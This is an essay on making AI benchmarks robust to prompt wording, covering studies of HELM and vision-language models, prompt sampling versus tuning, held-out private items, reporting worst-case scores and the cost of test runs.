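Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, wrote a much smaller prompt set, to test whether blur, darkness and obstructions make models misread street scenes. It has three categories:

1. a description prompt, "Describe the scene in this image";
2. a yes/no prompt about whether a particular object, such as a cyclist, is visible;
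3. a safety prompt, "Based on this image, is it safe to proceed forward?"

Cheng and Li give every model the same prompts, without worked examples or leading language, for both the clean and the damaged version of a picture. They therefore attribute any change in the replies solely to the damage. That is mostly right for these wordings, although replies also vary from run to run. But a model might handle blur under one wording and fail under another. To test for this, they would need at least one more wording of each prompt, used on both clean and damaged pictures.

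They acknowledge that phrasing can affect absolute scores and say they want to measure relative stability instead. Even with fixed prompts, the models did different tasks. CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures to text, ranked candidate objects, while Qwen2-VL wrote replies that a program had to interpret. The set's rules call for keyword matching in free-form replies, and a simple keyword search would count "no cyclists are visible" as a mention of cyclists.

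The strongest obstruction also covers about 25% of the image, but the scoring still requires the model to mention every safety-critical object in the original scene. If the rectangle hides the only cyclist, a model that doesn't mention a cyclist loses credit even though it is right about what it can see.

### Rerunning HELM with other prompts

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured what HELM's single prompt had concealed. They tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five prompting methods:

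- HELM's usual prompt, without worked examples or a request to reason;
- the same instruction in the layout used by DSPy, a program for building prompts;
- that layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning;
- an optimizer that collects questions the model answered well, tries random sets of up to three as worked examples, and keeps the set that scores best on separate validation questions;
- an optimizer that also searches over new instructions written by a language model.

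The table compares each model's average score under HELM's prompt with its highest average under any of the five methods.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 57.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Scores rose by six points on average, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. But the six models' ranking by overall HELM average stayed the same under all five methods.

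Some of the changes on individual benchmarks are clear. On GSM8K, GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 2.9 points under HELM's prompt but led by 6.5 when each model had its best prompt. Other changes leave the models nearly tied. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude moved from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 ahead. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the change of winner could be chance, but the disappearance of the 13-point gap could not.

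Most of the gain came from asking models to reason. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the new layout alone raised accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%, the request to reason raised it to 66.2%, and the optimizers raised it only to 66.3%. o3 Mini reasons even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, which probably explains why it gained the least. HELM's prompt was the same for every model, but in practice it discouraged reasoning in all of them except o3 Mini.

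These results are therefore better evidence about reasoning than about paraphrases. The clearest exception is Llama on GPQA, where the new layout with the same instruction raised the score from 40.4% to 55.8%. Aali and colleagues took some baseline scores from HELM's public leaderboard and ran others themselves, so a difference in setup could have contributed to that gain.

### One prompt, tuned prompts or a sample

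A suite can give all models the same prompt, search for the best prompt for each model, or give all models the same sample of prompts. In this invented example, which of two models ranks higher depends on which policy is used.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 72% | 66% |
| 4 | 73% | 68% |
| Best | 74% | 80% |
| Mean | 73% | 71% |

A wins by four points when wording 1 is the shared prompt, and by two when scores are averaged over the sample. B wins by six when each uses its own best prompt. B would also win by seven if a team followed the same single-prompt policy but chose wording 2.

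Comparing models on a single prompt shows which one does better with that prompt. This is the right comparison for a company that has already written its product's prompt and wants to choose a model to run it. It is a poor basis for a general ranking, because another reasonable wording may change the order.

Tuned prompts show what each model can do when someone has worked to improve its results. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities because a skilled user will also look for a prompt that works.

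But tuning needs safeguards too. If wording has no real effect but a fifth of the answers in a 200-item test are coin flips, someone who tries eight wordings and reports the highest score will gain about two points by luck. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final score. In a 200-item suite, that leaves 40 to 60 items, and with 50, a score of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points. The search should also be equally thorough for each model, as in the HELM study, which used the same optimizers and number of trials for every model.

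Testing models on a sample of prompts shows which does better for people who phrase their questions in different ways, though it may also show that the data are inconclusive. In the table, A's lead over B averages two points, but it varies so much between wordings that the standard error is about three. A did better on average across these four wordings, but that is weak evidence that it would do better on a fifth.

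The usual objection to shared prompts is that identical wording can favor one model, because its developer may have trained it on prompts similar to the test's. The HELM results support this objection when a test uses a single prompt. Sampling many wordings reduces the problem because a match with any one of them affects the score less, but it doesn't help if all the wordings share a feature that suits one model, such as a ban on reasoning. A suite meant for general comparisons should use sampled prompts for its main score and report tuned scores separately, with the search budget for each model.

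### Choosing and checking the wordings

Suppose several teams want to build a suite of 200 items like the mug question, each with a photograph and four options. They should first define the target set of prompts, because otherwise readers can't tell what the average score covers. They might define it as questions in English that an adult would type into a chat assistant, with the options listed and one letter as the answer. This set includes paraphrases and ordinary typing errors but excludes personas, JSON and instructions to hurry or guess, which change the task and belong in separate tests.

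The teams could then choose eight wordings: four paraphrases by different people, two versions with typing errors copied from real messages, and two with different layouts. Eight is a compromise that still leaves the spread uncertain. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6.

No set of eight wordings will match how every group of users writes. One remedy is to publish the score for each wording, so that readers can apply their own weights without rerunning the tests. If half of a company's users write like wording 2 in the table above and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, B beats A by 74% to 73%.

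Some organizations will want more than new weights. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI (2026) describes, helps organizations build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. That approach seems right for deciding whether to use a model in a particular hospital or bank. But custom assessments don't make two organizations' results comparable, so each organization should also run the shared wordings and report its own additions separately.

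People should then check that the wordings are equivalent, because the best automatic tools for this are themselves language models, which makes an automatic check alone partly circular. If each wording is a template around an unchanged question, checkers need to read the eight templates and a sample of completed prompts. If the questions change too, they need to read all 1,600 prompts, which takes one person about 13 hours at 30 seconds each, but the teams have to do this only once. For questions without a correct answer, the checkers should instead write down which part of a good reply must stay the same.

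Any fixed set of wordings is partly arbitrary, but the choice of wording affects scores much more when a test uses only one. Releasing numbered versions of the suite reduces the problem. The teams could replace two of the eight wordings each year and run a few models on both versions. If the new pair is four points harder than the old one, the overall average will fall by one point, and the results from the models run on both versions will show that the drop came from the change in wordings.

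### Fixing the inputs and the scoring

The suite should include the exact text of each prompt, including spaces and line breaks. In *Brittlebench*, extra line breaks changed the ranking of models more than paraphrases did. Testers should also publish the system prompt, or record that they couldn't see it, and list the reasoning setting, the maximum reply length and every other setting the provider lets them choose.

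Two teams may start with the same photograph but send different files because one team's software shrinks or compresses it. The suite should distribute the final image files with checksums (short codes that change if the file does) and specify whether the image comes before or after the question. A provider may still resize the image on its own servers, but every team will have sent the same file.

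Testers should score every model by the same rules and validate those rules separately for each wording, since scoring errors that affect only some wordings can look like prompt sensitivity. Checking a few replies isn't enough to rule this out. If a person reads 25 replies to one wording and finds no scoring errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%. It is more efficient to read the replies to items whose score changed between wordings, because scoring errors on those items distort the measured sensitivity most.

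Refusals and unreadable replies should have their own columns in the results. A suite that uses an LLM judge should specify the judge's model and instructions, and testers should compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

### Repeats, controls and pathway tests

Testers should run each prompt at least twice, and three times if the budget allows, with the wordings in random order and the repeats spread over several days.

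One of the eight wordings should also stay in every version of the suite as a control. A team that adds a model months later can rerun the control on one of the earlier models, which takes 200 calls. If that model's score has changed by more than run-to-run variation would explain, the team should rerun the earlier models before comparing them with the new one.

Rewording alone won't reveal whether a model used the photograph, so the suite also needs pathway tests. Three altered inputs would cover the main possibilities:

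| Altered input | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Photograph removed | Whether the text is enough to find the answer |
| Photograph replaced by one with a different answer | Whether the answer follows the picture |
| Question removed, photograph and options kept | Whether the right option stands out by itself |

The testers should write down their predictions before testing and set a chance baseline for each test. With four answer options, random guessing would score 25%, but a model that always answers "left" will score 40% if "left" is correct for 40% of the items. The suite should make each answer correct equally often, or report the score from always choosing the most common correct answer. It should also fix the wording of the request, because the MIRAGE experiments showed that telling a model its image is missing can change the score.

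### Keeping part of the suite private

Once a suite is public, developers can train on it, by accident or on purpose. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, has practice prompts for developers and separate, hidden prompts for official results.

If the teams keep 100 of the 200 items private, they can compare each model's scores on the two halves. A model that does much better on the public half may have seen it in training. But at accuracy near 70%, the gap between halves has a standard error of about 6 points, so only a gap of 12 points or more would stand out from sampling noise. Testing several models that predate the suite's publication would show whether one half is harder.

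Some of the wordings should be private too. A developer could train a model to handle the eight published templates without making its results any more consistent under other wordings. Testing the public items with two or three unpublished wordings would expose this.

AITE can keep its data hidden because developers submit their models to NIST. A tester with black-box access has to send the private items to the provider and rely on the provider not to keep or train on them. The tester can reduce this exposure, but not remove it, by running the items rarely and replacing them over time.

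Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, since outsiders can't inspect the items. The teams could publish each private batch when they retire it. Even good results on hidden data may not carry over, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

### Reporting the results

A report should give at least the mean, the worst case, the spread and the uncertainty. For the models in the invented example, it would look like this:

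| | Mean | Worst wording | Spread over 4 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 72% | 2 points |
| Model B | 71% | 66% | 14 points |

The means differ by only two points, but someone who needs predictable performance has a good reason to prefer A. The worst case matters most for assessing risk, as the International Network also advises. Both the worst case and the spread should be reported with the number of wordings tested.

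If testers claim that a result holds beyond the suite, their uncertainty estimate should include variation across wordings as well as items. They can estimate both together with a mixed model, which treats a result as a sum of fixed and random effects. NIST used mixed models to analyse the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Testers should also publish the result for every item, wording and repeat, at least for the public items, so that readers who disagree with the suite's weights or scoring could recalculate the results.

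### What it costs

The main test in this design takes 200 items × 8 wordings × 3 repeats, or 4,800 calls. The three altered inputs, each run in one wording with three repeats, add 1,800, for a total of 6,600 calls per model. At an assumed two cents per call, that is $132, though long reasoning could make it much more. For an outside evaluator with a few days of access and a limit on requests, time may be more limiting than money.

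These calls measure sensitivity well but the average rather imprecisely. With a 3-point wording effect and the mix of stable and unstable items from the earlier statistical example, the standard error of the average is still about 3 points. Around 85% of the remaining variance comes from having only 200 items. A tester who cared only about the average could ask 4,800 different items once each, spread over the eight wordings, and cut the error to about 1.2 points, but writing that many good items would cost far more than the calls. Comparisons between models need fewer items, because part of each item's difficulty cancels out when every model answers it.

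The best way to reduce the number of runs is to repeat only a quarter of the items. That is enough to estimate run-to-run variation, which is an average over the whole test. The altered inputs need only one run each, since 200 replies are enough to tell 25% accuracy from 50%.

| Part | Full design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| Every item in eight wordings | 200 × 8 × 3 = 4,800 | 200 × 8 × 1 = 1,600 |
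| Two extra repeats on 50 items | – | 50 × 8 × 2 = 800 |
| Three altered inputs | 200 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 | 200 × 3 × 1 = 600 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,000 |

The reduced design costs less than half as much and still measures everything in the specification, but its estimates for individual items are less precise. Cutting the number of wordings would be a worse way to save money, because a standard deviation estimated from three or four wordings is very unreliable.

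The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. With only 1,000 calls for this kind of suite, an evaluator could ask 100 items in all eight wordings, repeat the control wording once, and run the items once without their photographs. The results would be too imprecise to rank similar models, but they would still reveal a model whose score depends heavily on the wording or barely drops without the photographs.
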